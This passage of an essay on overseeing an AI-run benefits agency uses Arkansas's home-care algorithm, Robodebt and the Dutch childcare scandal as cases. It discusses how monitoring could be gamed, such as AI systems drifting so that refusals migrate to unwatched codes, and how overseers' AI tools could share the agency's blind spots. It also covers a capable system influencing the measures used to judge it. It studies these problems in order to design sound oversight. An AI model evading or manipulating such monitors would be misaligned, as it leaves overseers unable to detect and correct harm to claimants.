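Stopping the agency from managing the codes is harder. If overseers watch "insufficient medical evidence" closely, the contractor may keep adjusting the system until that figure stops rising, and the extra refusals may turn up under other codes even if no one meant to cheat. Suppose the 240 extra refusals a month are spread evenly over four other grounds, each of which used to account for 400. Each would rise to 460, an increase of only about two standard errors. Total refusals would rise from 3,000 to 3,240,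 or about 3.7 standard errors, which is still noticeable but less so than the 5.9 for the single code.

If the extra refusals became abandoned claims instead, even the total number of refusals would stay the same. The auditor therefore needs to account for all 10,000 claims each month, including withdrawn and pending ones. This makes a change harder to hide but gives the agency more categories to manage.

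Caputo notes that reviewing human agencies' records has encouraged them to invest in "review-proof paper trails" instead of better decisions. Monitoring an AI-run agency by its codes could have a similar effect. An attempt to detect one kind of drift would then cause another, in which the measure replaces the aim. The danger is greatest when the figures determine the contractor's pay or the director's bonus. It is smaller when a rise in the use of a code only prompts an auditor to open the files, though a contractor who dislikes scrutiny would still have some reason to keep the figures flat.

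At least one check should therefore not depend on the codes, and the independent medical examinations of 100 randomly chosen refused claimants a month would meet that need. If the share of wrongful refusals doubled from 10% to 20%, the results from a month before and a month after the change would differ by about two standard errors, whatever grounds the letters gave. Results from a quarter before and a quarter after would differ by about three and a half. The agency would also have to examine some people who withdrew their claims, because otherwise a system that exhausted claimants until they gave up would pass the test.

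## Who notices: citizens, officials and legislators

Few agencies have an auditor who keeps an archive, reruns old claims and commissions medical examinations. Overseers usually learn of problems through complaints, and whether anyone complains depends on who reads the agency's reasons and what they can tell from them.

### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their staff routinely inspect the agency's work for problems. In fire-alarm oversight, they make it easy for the people a law affects to learn what the agency is doing and to complain, and then they respond to the complaints.

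Legislators have good reason to prefer fire-alarm oversight, in which they respond to complaints. If they spend a week reading routine refusals, they will mostly find decisions that nobody minds, and no voter will thank them for it, whereas a constituent whose benefit they get restored may remember it at the next election. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument that members of Congress gain little politically from the time and effort they put into oversight, and adds that fire-alarm oversight makes headlines. Still, Congress does a good deal of oversight that no complaint prompted.

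Required reasons help to make alarms possible. A claimant who knows why the agency refused her can judge whether to complain, and to whom.

### Why the warning has to come first

Alerting legislators to an agency's action is of little use if they can't undo it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that administrative procedures help politicians control agencies. Their 1989 paper, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explained why politicians can't rely on correcting an agency afterwards.

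Suppose a change in the benefits law needs the agreement of two legislative chambers and a president. One chamber would prefer 2 wrongful refusals for every 100 eligible claimants, the other 4 and the president 6, because they weigh the harm of refusals differently against the cost of paying people who don't qualify. Each is less satisfied the further the actual figure is from its preferred one. They pass a law that aims at 4.

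If the AI systems drift to 5, the president likes the result better than the law he signed, and he will veto any correction. If they drift to 7, all three want the figure to come down, but the president will reject anything below 5, because 4 is further from his preferred figure than 7 is. The original bargain cannot be restored, even though everyone knows what the agency did and nobody's preferences have changed. The article makes the same argument with two-dimensional diagrams. It assumes the agency moves only once and concedes that repeated dealings could be more complicated.

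McCubbins and colleagues therefore expect legislators to rely on procedures that operate before a decision. If an agency has to announce a proposed change, take comments and publish its evidence and reasons, it can't surprise legislators with a policy that is already in place. The groups that the law was meant to help get a warning, and they can go to their representatives before the new policy gains supporters. Legislators can also influence who is able to object, for instance by funding poorly organised groups to take part or by deciding which side has to prove its case. McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck, and they expect the agency to then follow the wishes of the favoured groups without legislators having to watch it.

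A software update can change how claims are decided without warning. Caputo would require notice of material model changes, which could provide that warning. The argument of McCubbins and colleagues implies that the notice should come before the new version starts deciding claims, while objectors can still stop it.

The evidence is mixed on whether administrative procedures favour the groups legislators want to help. The political scientist Steven Balla tested this in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) by studying a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays to doctors. The agency running the reform responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Balla allows that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

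Stiglitz objects in *The Reasoning State* that a wish to control agencies can't fully explain why Congress almost unanimously passed the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the statute behind many of these duties. In his view, voters trust agencies that have to give their reasons publicly more than they trust legislators who don't have to. Noll, in *Reasoning for Votes*, accepts the point about Congress but replies that voters may have liked fair procedures because of the policies those procedures produced. He still counts advance warning to legislators among the Act's effects.

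Neither side settles what legislators do after they receive a warning. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars knew far less about individual legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures that are supposed to prompt those decisions.

### The Arkansas home-care cuts

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home help disabled and frail elderly people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, and almost half of the recipients had their services reduced, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022). A group who sued said their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

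Two recipients, Jacobs and Ledgerwood, challenged their cuts almost at once. In June 2016 a hearing officer overturned Ledgerwood's cut because the state had not adequately explained it in writing. A federal judge found the same fault in Jacobs's case after a three-day trial that October, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. He ordered the state to explain cuts in plain terms, with specific references to its method and to the person's health. But Jacobs lost her separate claim about whether the programme had ascertainable standards, as the judgment in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* records, and the state could go on using the algorithm.

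Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court over how the department had adopted the algorithm. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the department's public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The algorithm had been in use for 28 months when he barred the department from applying it to anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

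An adequate notice would have given recipients and their lawyers the early warning that McCubbins and colleagues have in mind. Without it, the objectors were trying to undo an established policy. The federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas that it could not go back to letting nurses decide (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). In the same week as the ruling, the department proposed an emergency rule allowing the algorithm, and the state's Legislative Council approved it (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). Legislators knew about the objections but kept the policy. The judge later held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding. In a dissent, the chief justice wrote that the department appeared to have got around the first order by "running to the legislature"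 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

After the department replaced the algorithm in 2019, it cut the services of three people who had appealed and asked, as the law allowed, to keep them until their hearings. The department conceded that this was a mistake, but restored their services only after they sued or their lawyer contacted it. The three said the same thing had happened to at least 30 others. The state settled in 2023, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

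### What citizens can and can't see

People in Arkansas noticed the cuts because they were large and sudden, and because each person knew how many hours of care she had received before. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose assessment system Arkansas used, recommends letting people on an old programme keep their care or adjusting it gradually. He said Arkansas ignored this advice and people "screamed", according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

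His advice was humane, but an agency could also follow it to make the same cut with much less protest. A 43% cut would take about 17 hours at once from someone who gets 40 hours of help a week. If the agency spread the cut over five years, each year's reduction would take about half an hour a day. Every letter might be honest, and each cut might be too small to be worth a lawyer's time.

Complaints also come mostly from people who lose. Arkansas officials said a substantial share of people had gained hours, while recipients replied that the state could not produce data on gains or losses. People who gain have no reason to sue, so lawsuits could not settle that argument. Similarly, if the imaginary benefits agency began paying thousands of people who didn't qualify, each taxpayer would lose too little to notice.

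Even people who lose a lot may not realise that their losses have a common cause. About 100 of the benefits agency's 3,000 monthly refusals come from the hidden six-month rule. If a tenth of refused claimants appeal and ten legal aid offices share the cases evenly, each office sees about 30 appeals a month, of which one is due to the rule. That is too few for any adviser to find the pattern. If the offices pooled their cases and included the date of each medical report, they would have about 120 appeals due to the rule after a year. A lawyer comparing them might notice that people with serious, well-documented conditions kept losing when their reports were old, even though the refusal letters never mentioned the reports' age.

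Someone has to pool the appeals, though. In Arkansas, Legal Aid did this, with lawyers who understood the programme and clients it could bring together. People who give up before a decision, or who have no organisation to turn to, don't enter any pool of appeals. Only something like the auditor's random medical examinations would reach them.

Fries accepts that most people can't easily understand his algorithm, but doesn't see this as a problem. He compares it to his washing machine, which isn't simple either. A person can indeed benefit from a formula she can't follow. But someone with a broken washing machine can see that her clothes are still dirty, whereas a claimant may not know what the right decision would have been. To raise a useful alarm, she needs to know what changed since her last assessment and what evidence would have led to a different result, though she doesn't need the whole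 formula.

A recent ruling may make it harder to challenge a poorly explained loss of benefits in federal court. Nebraska told Gillian Filyaw in 2024 that she no longer qualified for Medicaid, and she sued state officials, arguing that the notice violated her right to due process. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit ruled that she had not alleged an ongoing violation, so the state's constitutional immunity barred her suit, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. The same court had let a 2022 Arkansas case proceed because the state reassessed people every year and the harm was likely to recur. In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), Filyaw has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether suits like hers allege an ongoing violation. If the ruling stands, a person who loses a benefit once, with a poor explanation, may have to rely on state courts and the agency's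 own appeals.

### What legislators need to read

One claimant's story may move a legislator to act, but she can't tell from it whether the other 2,999 refusals that month were sound. Statistics organised around the agency's own codes wouldn't help her much either. She needs to know whether the agency is still doing what the legislature set it up to do.

A useful summary would therefore start from the purposes in the law. For the benefits agency, it would give how long eligible people waited, the estimated share of them the agency wrongly refused, and the share of payments that were wrongful, each beside the figure for the year the law took effect. It should also describe how the systems settled conflicts between those purposes. For example, a legislator might read that requests for second medical reports prevented 50 wrongful payments last quarter and made 2,000 eligible people wait three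 weeks longer. She could decide, without knowing anything about the software, whether that was what she had voted for.

The auditor should write this summary, because the agency would be tempted to choose flattering figures. Legislators should also receive it regularly, before there is a crisis. The Arkansas council had only a few days between the court's ruling and its vote on the emergency rule. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight can have a significant effect on agencies, but legislators have to know what to ask about.

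### Losing the officials who notice

Agency officials see far more cases than any claimant and know far more about each one than a legislator. They also read the reasons their colleagues give for decisions. A clerk who has handled disability claims for ten years may notice that refusals have started to look odd long before she can prove anything. She can raise an objection with her manager, refuse to sign or, as a last resort, tell a journalist.

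Automation removes many of these people and leaves others with less power to object. In Idaho, which also used a formula to allocate money for home care, the officials who heard appeals could not understand the formula either. According to the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who challenged it, they felt it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result. Caputo writes that the US federal government is cutting its expert staff while it adopts AI. A rule from February 2026 also created a category of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will, which gives them more to lose by objecting.

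The officials who stay may also get worse at noticing errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his research came to rely more on AI systems that just gave them answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious mistakes. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce this reliance only in some cases, such as when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. An official with a target of 50 approvals a day will probably not check many explanations.

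To keep some of this knowledge, the benefits agency could have experienced examiners decide 200 randomly chosen claims a month without seeing the AI systems' decisions. At two hours a claim, this would take 400 hours, or about three full-time examiners. The examiners would stay in practice, and they could write down anything that seemed strange when they compared their decisions with the systems'. Spatola recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. The agency could do this by occasionally giving them decisions it knows are wrong.

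Three examiners can't replace several hundred clerks, each of whom might have noticed a different problem or refused to go along with it. The insiders who know most about an AI-run agency may be the contractor's engineers, so the law should let them report concerns to the auditor without breaching a confidentiality agreement. The agency could also instruct the AI systems to alert the auditor when an order seems to conflict with the law. But whoever configures the systems could remove that instruction, and a system is unlikely to report a mistake it can't recognise. Governments may also fail to act on what people notice. In the Australian and Dutch benefits scandals, officials had warnings years before their governments changed course.

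### Reasons that only insiders read

An agency can't publish every reason. If the benefits agency explained exactly how it detects forged medical reports, forgers would adapt. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the legal scholar Deeks studies a more extreme case, American national security decisions such as freezing someone's assets or authorising a covert operation. Officials often write down their reasons for these decisions even though the public, and often courts and Congress, will never see them.

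Deeks argues that giving reasons in secret improves decisions and restrains the people who make them, though less than giving reasons publicly would. She finds several audiences for secret reasons, including the officials who have to carry out the decision, future administrations and foreign allies. Officials may also write for what she calls a notional public, which would judge the reasoning if it ever came out. She is comparing secret reasons with no reasons at all, and she thinks public ones are almost always preferable.

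Automation weakens two of these audiences, officials and the public. When software carries out a decision, no official has to read the reasons before acting on them. Fewer people are also in a position to leak the document, so whoever writes it has less reason to fear that the public will see it. Stiglitz found that having to give reasons restrains people mainly when they expect someone to review those reasons, so both changes could weaken that restraint.

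An AI-run agency that keeps some of its reasons secret therefore needs a named outside reader with access to the full file, such as an inspector or a legislative committee. According to Deeks, Congress already often requires secret reasons by statute. The benefits agency could disclose that it has a secret rule, what the rule is for and how many claims it affected, while the inspector checks the rule itself.

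### AI tools for overseers

The case for optimism is that AI can also help people outside an agency. Caputo argues that it could reduce the work of reading the agency's records. Judges, legislators and citizens, who have little time and no specialist training, could ask questions in ordinary language about a record of thousands of pages and follow links back to the original documents.

For Congress, he imagines a system that holds every major new rule and its record. A legislator's staff could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the conclusion would change under different ones. The system could also alert them to rules on matters they care about, so they would depend less on interest groups to raise the alarm. In effect, police-patrol oversight would take less work. For claimants, he suggests letters that explain what evidence was missing, along with help in understanding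 deadlines and appeals. He acknowledges that none of this will make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

Caputo also sees several dangers. If an agency runs the tool that explains its proposals, it could use the tool to play down their costs. Outside groups could flood the agency with fake comments, making real warnings harder to notice. A benefits agency may find this easier to prevent, since it can check that a complaint comes from a real claimant. Wealthier parties will afford better tools, and companies that supply an agency's AI could gain leverage over it. His remedies include independent checks on samples of the tools' explanations, rights to audit suppliers, and enough government staff to evaluate the suppliers' products.

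The overseer's tool may also have the same faults as the agency's systems. If a model has learned to treat old medical reports as weak evidence, a legislator's assistant built on the same model may fail to flag the six-month refusals as a problem. Suppose two readers each miss one faulty rule in five. Together they will miss only about one in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in five if they make the same mistakes.

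Spatola's findings suggest that legislators' staff could come to depend on these tools as much as agency officials do. In practice, staff would never look at the rules a tool doesn't flag. The auditor can test whether the tool misses faulty rules by planting one in a copy of the agency's records. She should repeat the test with different faults after each update, and have people read some of the original records without the tool.

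Most legislators would not have an expert to go through these records for them, so without a tool the records would go unread. Even a tool that missed half of the faulty rules could be a large improvement, provided nobody took a lack of warnings as proof that the agency was on course.

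## From noticing drift to changing course

Suppose the auditor at the imaginary benefits agency proves in July that the AI systems are refusing claims because of the hidden six-month rule. Even if her report is clear and the director believes it, the refusals may continue.

To stop the wrongful refusals, the director needs authority over the systems' goals. If the legislature has written a savings target into the budget, she may have no right to lower it. She also needs a way to change the rule that causes the refusals. She can overturn one refusal or reword the letters, but neither removes the rule, and the contract may allow only the contractor to change the software.

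She then needs another way to decide claims. Deciding 10,000 claims a month by hand, at two hours each, would take 20,000 hours, or about 150 full-time examiners. An agency that has kept only three examiners can't switch its systems off for long. If it archived the version that ran before the rule appeared, it may be able to restore it within days. Arkansas couldn't replace its home-care algorithm with the earlier method, nurses' judgement, because the federal Medicaid agency had ruled that out.

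Even with all of this, she needs enough time to act before the harm becomes too large to undo, and she needs a motive. Removing the rule means paying about a hundred more people a month and admitting that the agency wrongly refused many others. If nobody outside the agency has seen the auditor's report, leaving the rule alone is easier.

### Who actually decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

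In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike to anyone who hasn't investigated them. At least one would be a disaster, so the boss won't pick at random. If she has investigated, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate has, she approves what he proposes, as long as she expects his proposals to be better on average than doing nothing. If she is informed with probability E and he with probability e, he has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, although she always keeps the right to overrule him.

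Suppose the contractor could make 100 changes to the benefits agency's systems in a year. It understands the effects of 95% of them, while the director has time to understand 10%. On average, she decides 10 of the changes and the contractor decides about 86. For the remaining four or five, neither knows enough to go ahead. If better reasons let her understand 40 of the changes, the contractor decides only 57. The best argument for required reasons is that they return real authority to the director, who already has formal authority.

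Aghion and Tirole also found that closer supervision can leave an organisation knowing less, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate. This effect may be weaker with an AI system, which doesn't lose interest in its work when someone overrules it, though the contractor's engineers might.

The model assumes that an informed boss with the right to decide will get what she wants. But in government, the person who understands a fault, the person who can fix it and the person who wants to fix it are often different people.

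### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward in the 2015 budget, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later official inquiry. The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who worked for six months, earning A$26,000, and then claimed benefits for six months with no income would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The department would then demand money back unless she could show otherwise. In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

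Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned in late 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaged income. But the proposal ministers received in 2015 said the scheme needed no change in the law.

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He made several similar rulings that year. His reasons identified the fault exactly, but the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. The Canberra Times reports that an appeal to the second level would have made the cases public, but neither the Department of Human Services nor the Department of Social Services appealed. The Royal Commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging income, while the lack of an appeal shielded Social Services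 from bad publicity.

Recipients then had to start again in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, but the government dropped her debt before the court could rule on the method. Deanna Amato also sued. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone and conceded her case, and the court declared her debt unlawful. That was almost five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. A settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023).

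The government had the authority and the means to correct the scheme much earlier, but it had no motive to, because its budget relied on the savings. It could have stopped averaging at any time and returned to checking suspected overpayments against payslips and employers' records, though this was slower and more expensive. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light", in a preface quoted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

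Formal authority did little to settle who was responsible. Australia's anti-corruption commission later investigated people the Royal Commission had referred to it. After its final report, a former minister said that the departments' advice had been wrong and that he had "relied upon, and followed, that advice", according to AAP. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was saying that the officials held real authority. But Holmes was dismayed by the lengths to which officials had gone to please ministers who wanted savings. If both accounts are right, the minister deferred to advice that officials had shaped to suit ministers, and nobody asked independently whether the scheme was legal.

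More detailed reasons would not have helped, because Carney had already given the department an accurate account of the fault. His rulings needed to reach people who had a motive to act on them. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address this. According to The Canberra Times, they include systems for bringing significant tribunal decisions to departments' attention and for publishing them. Another would set up a body to monitor automated decisions across government (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

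### The Dutch memo

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. Some had made only small paperwork mistakes but had to return tens of thousands of euros. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, wrote an internal memo about parents who had used one childminding agency. She concluded that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The memo became public only in October 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

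Palmen understood the fault but could not correct it, and the managers who could have started to correct it set her memo aside. Members of parliament who were pressing the government about the affair had a motive to act on the memo but had not seen it.

The managers could also say they lacked authority over part of the problem. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the office's view that the law required it to reclaim the whole benefit even when parents had left only a small share of their childcare costs unpaid. That gave officials an excuse for the harsh repayments, but not for the treatment of these parents that Palmen had objected to.

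### What delay costs

Suppose the slow drift in refusals for insufficient evidence at the benefits agency begins in February, and all the extra refusals are wrongful. There are 20 in the first month and 40 in the second, and the monthly number keeps rising by 20. The total after n months is 10n(n + 1).

| Months before correction | Wrongful refusals in the last month | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 200 |
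| 6 | 120 | 420 |
| 12 | 240 | 1,560 |
| 18 | 360 | 3,420 |
| 24 | 480 | 6,000 |
| 32 | 640 | 10,560 |

Waiting two years instead of one nearly quadruples the number of people harmed, because more people are harmed each month than the month before. If the hidden rule had caused a steady 100 wrongful refusals a month, waiting twice as long would only have doubled the total.

An auditor who compares each month with a fixed baseline would be fairly confident of the drift after six months, when 420 people have lost their benefits. If the agency then takes another year to correct it, the total reaches 3,420, so 3,000 people lose their benefits after the auditor detected the drift. Detecting it two months sooner, with the same year's wait, would spare 700 people. Cutting the wait from twelve months to six would spare 1,860. An agency that spends heavily on monitoring may therefore protect more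 people by using some of that money to change its contract, budget and approval process so that it can correct drift faster.

The director could act before the investigation is complete, but a crude measure can be expensive. In the sixth month, the agency refuses 920 claims for insufficient evidence, of which 120 are wrongful. If she suspended all refusals on that ground, she would protect those 120 people but also pay the 800 who didn't qualify. Restoring the earlier version of the software would avoid most of that cost. Neither measure helps the people the agency has already refused, so she would also have to reopen their claims.

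### Whether a public hearing changes anything

Legislators usually can't change an agency's software, but they can question its director in public. Feinstein tested whether such hearings change what agencies do, using 14,431 criticisms of US federal agencies made between 1991 and 2012. The criticisms came from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office's lists of agencies' main challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each one, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the same agency and subject within a year, and whether the same kind of criticism recurred in the year after that.

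Congress might hold hearings on problems that are unusually prominent or easy to fix, so simply comparing criticisms that led to hearings with those that did not would be misleading. Feinstein therefore matched each of the 5,202 criticisms that led to a hearing with one that did not, from the same two-year Congress and on the same subject. He also matched them closely on press attention, the type of agency, and how far the agency, the committee and the whole chamber differed politically.

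The problem came up again in 33.3% of cases with a hearing and 40.9% of cases without one, a fall of 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5% in relative terms. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented 47 recurrences a year. But his data contain only about 236 problems a year that led to a hearing, and a fall of 7.6 points among those would mean about 18 fewer recurrences.

The effect is modest but worth having, if the comparison is fair. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure everything that might matter, such as a problem's importance to donors or interest groups. His measure of success is also indirect, because it may reflect editorial writers losing interest in a fault rather than the agency correcting it. For the most politically sensitive problems, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, and chance could explain it.

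One of his examples shows how much averages can hide, because the same legislators pressed the same officials about two faults at one hearing and only one was corrected. In February 2002 a House subcommittee criticised the federal road safety agency for missing two deadlines that Congress had set after a series of deaths involving Firestone tyres. Within nine months of the hearing, the agency finished the first phase of a system for collecting defect reports. It also issued a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings, but a court struck that down for failing to do what the law required, and the agency still had no final replacement in September 2004.

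A committee may also choose not to hold a hearing. Only the full Congress can pass a law to punish an agency that ignores a committee, and it may pass one that the committee dislikes. Feinstein found that committees held more hearings when their views were close to those of the whole chamber. If the committee overseeing the benefits agency favoured strictness, it might read an excellent report on wrongful refusals and still not hold a hearing.

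Feinstein presumes that hearings work mostly because agencies fear new legislation, though he doesn't claim to know. Embarrassment might be enough, or officials who privately agreed with the criticism might be promoted and make the changes. At an AI-run agency, there would be fewer such officials as the staff shrank. Fear and embarrassment would still affect the director, but that would help claimants only if she could make the contractor act.

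### Courts that defer to audits

A court can order an agency to change course, but judges may not be able to tell whether an AI system works properly. Caputo proposes that courts defer to audits. He thinks demanding fuller explanations of the system's decisions would be a mistake, because an agency could invent a plausible story after the fact.

Under this proposal, a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had done the testing, monitoring and record-keeping that the Model and System Dossier calls for, and had independent confirmation that it met the standards. Agencies that skipped this work would face more sceptical judges. A claimant couldn't win just by saying that AI is untrustworthy, but could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit had missed, and could use the agency's own documentation to find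 it.

The proposal could make agencies easier to steer by giving them a selfish reason to keep the records that others need to correct them. Caputo wants several layers of auditors, because an agency's own audit unit may share the blind spots of the people it checks. Outside auditors, such as inspectors general, would supplement that unit, and a central body would examine the systems that affect people most.

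But an audit can also protect a fault it didn't catch. If the benefits agency passed its audit in January and the six-month rule appeared in March, a claimant in April would have to overcome a presumption in the agency's favour with evidence she probably couldn't gather alone. To prevent this, the presumption could lapse whenever the agency made a material change to the system without a new audit, or left an auditor's finding unresolved for more than, say, 60 days. The agency would then lose something by delaying, unlike the two Australian departments that left Carney's rulings unanswered.

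The proposal would also have had a limited effect on Robodebt. Software can average incomes correctly and still produce unlawful debts, so a technical audit might have passed the software. Caputo's presumption covers only the technical parts of a decision, and a court could still rule that the law forbade the method. Someone would still have had to bring the case to a court that publishes its rulings.

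When a challenger wins, the judge has to choose a remedy. Cancelling every decision that a faulty system made could leave huge numbers of people without a settled decision, including many whom the fault didn't affect. Caputo suggests that courts may often do better to leave the decisions in force while the agency repairs the system, or to order a specific change. He accepts that a court may have to set the decisions aside if eligible people were systematically refused. Good records make a narrower order possible. For example, a judge could order the benefits agency to reopen only the refusals in which the doctor's report was more than six months old.

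Caputo also says that his scheme will fail unless the cost of audits grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems they cover. If the two grow together, he writes, his proposal will add another layer of paperwork to the many that agencies already carry.

### When separate checks fail together

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a tribunal, an ombudsman, a court and a legislature could all fail at once if the institution they oversee becomes much more capable than they are. They may therefore not amount to four separate chances to catch a fault.

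Rost begins with central banks, where oversight works because the parts of accountability (information, debate and consequences) can fail separately, and each can make up for weakness in another. If a bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and eventually replace her. Rost argues that this independence disappears when a system is far beyond its overseers' understanding. They can't follow its reasons, judge its answers or know when to punish it, because all three depend on their ability to evaluate its performance for themselves.

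Rost's argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, but he thinks the pattern applies wherever the gap in ability grows faster than the tools for closing it. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements of checks failing in this way. He acknowledges that part of his conclusion would change if the system's reasoning were only hidden rather than beyond human understanding, because better tools might then reveal it. Several systems checking one another might also avoid some of the problems he finds with a single one.

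This matters even if overseers share only some of their blind spots. Suppose three overseers each miss 20% of faults, and half of each one's misses are faults that none of them can understand. Together they will miss about 10% of faults, instead of the 0.8% expected if their mistakes were unrelated, and adding a fourth overseer of the same kind will hardly help.

Robodebt suggests that Rost's explanation is too narrow. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), Holmes found that the existing checks were ineffective, and the Royal Commission recommended strengthening several, including the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Averaging is simple arithmetic, so a gap in ability can't explain why these bodies failed to stop the scheme. The Ombudsman relied on the departments to describe their legal advice, and they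 misled his office. The tribunal understood the fault but depended on the department to apply its reasoning beyond the individual case. Overseers can therefore fail together, even when they understand the system, because they depend on the same institution's honesty or cooperation.

Some checks, such as medically examining a random sample of refused claimants, need very little understanding of the system. Rost objects that a sufficiently capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. That is a serious worry for areas like economic policy, where people may argue for years about what caused a recession, but much less so for a doctor's finding about whether one person is disabled.

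### Leverage

All of these routes to correction assume that a government has to respond when a court rules against it or voters turn on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to respond largely because they depend on citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to shoot. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

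AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes on the profits from it could replace taxes on wages. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders. Elections might continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring the result. On this argument, required reasons can't replace lost leverage. The benefits agency could truthfully announce that it was cutting payments because the state no longer needed the recipients, and nobody would be able to reverse the decision even though everyone understood it.

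A defender of required reasons can reply that people still have leverage, and that legibility helps them use it before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can currently intervene, and one of their suggested remedies is to require that people can understand AI systems or their outputs. They are less hopeful about restrictions on AI, which they expect to be mostly stopgaps because companies and countries would gain so much by evading them.

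Robodebt gives the reply some support. People on welfare have little economic leverage, since they pay relatively little income tax and the government doesn't depend heavily on their work. They still won in court, and the Royal Commission came about because the party that won the next election had promised one, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that courts and elections had this power only because Australia's government depended on its people as a whole, and one case can't settle whether that is true. Norway, another partial counterexample, remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that people need to build their protections while the government still depends on them.

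The reply also assumes that people will use the warning to protect their leverage, but they might only fix the immediate fault. A legislature could read about the six-month rule, have the contractor remove it, and still let the agency dismiss another hundred examiners the same year, which would make the next correction harder.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic about how much extra time people can gain. In his simulation, people irreversibly lose the capacity to govern after 15 to 20 years. Giving them ways to contest decisions, and reserving some attention for the most serious problems, delays this loss to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. These figures come from a model, not from observing any government, so they are weak evidence about timing. If he is roughly right, though, the extra decade or more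 is long enough to pass laws, train staff and rewrite contracts.

Legislators are more likely to use that time well if they can see their leverage shrinking. A report on wrongful refusals doesn't show how many examiners the agency still employs or how long it could operate without its contractor. If legislators learn that the number of examiners has fallen from 150 to 100, they can stop the cuts while the agency can still decide most of its claims by hand. If they find out only when three are left, they will have to find and train 147 people before they can credibly threaten to switch the systems off.

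## Which kinds of reasons support correction

Legislators could learn more about their remaining power over the benefits agency from a yearly count of its examiners than from 3,000 refusal letters a month, though the letters still matter to the people who receive them. Reasons have different uses, and an agency required only to give "its reasons" will probably choose the ones that burden it least.

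Eight kinds of reasons recur in administrative law, political philosophy and proposals for governing AI. In the examples below, the agency has adopted its six-month rule openly.

| Kind of reason | What it states | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
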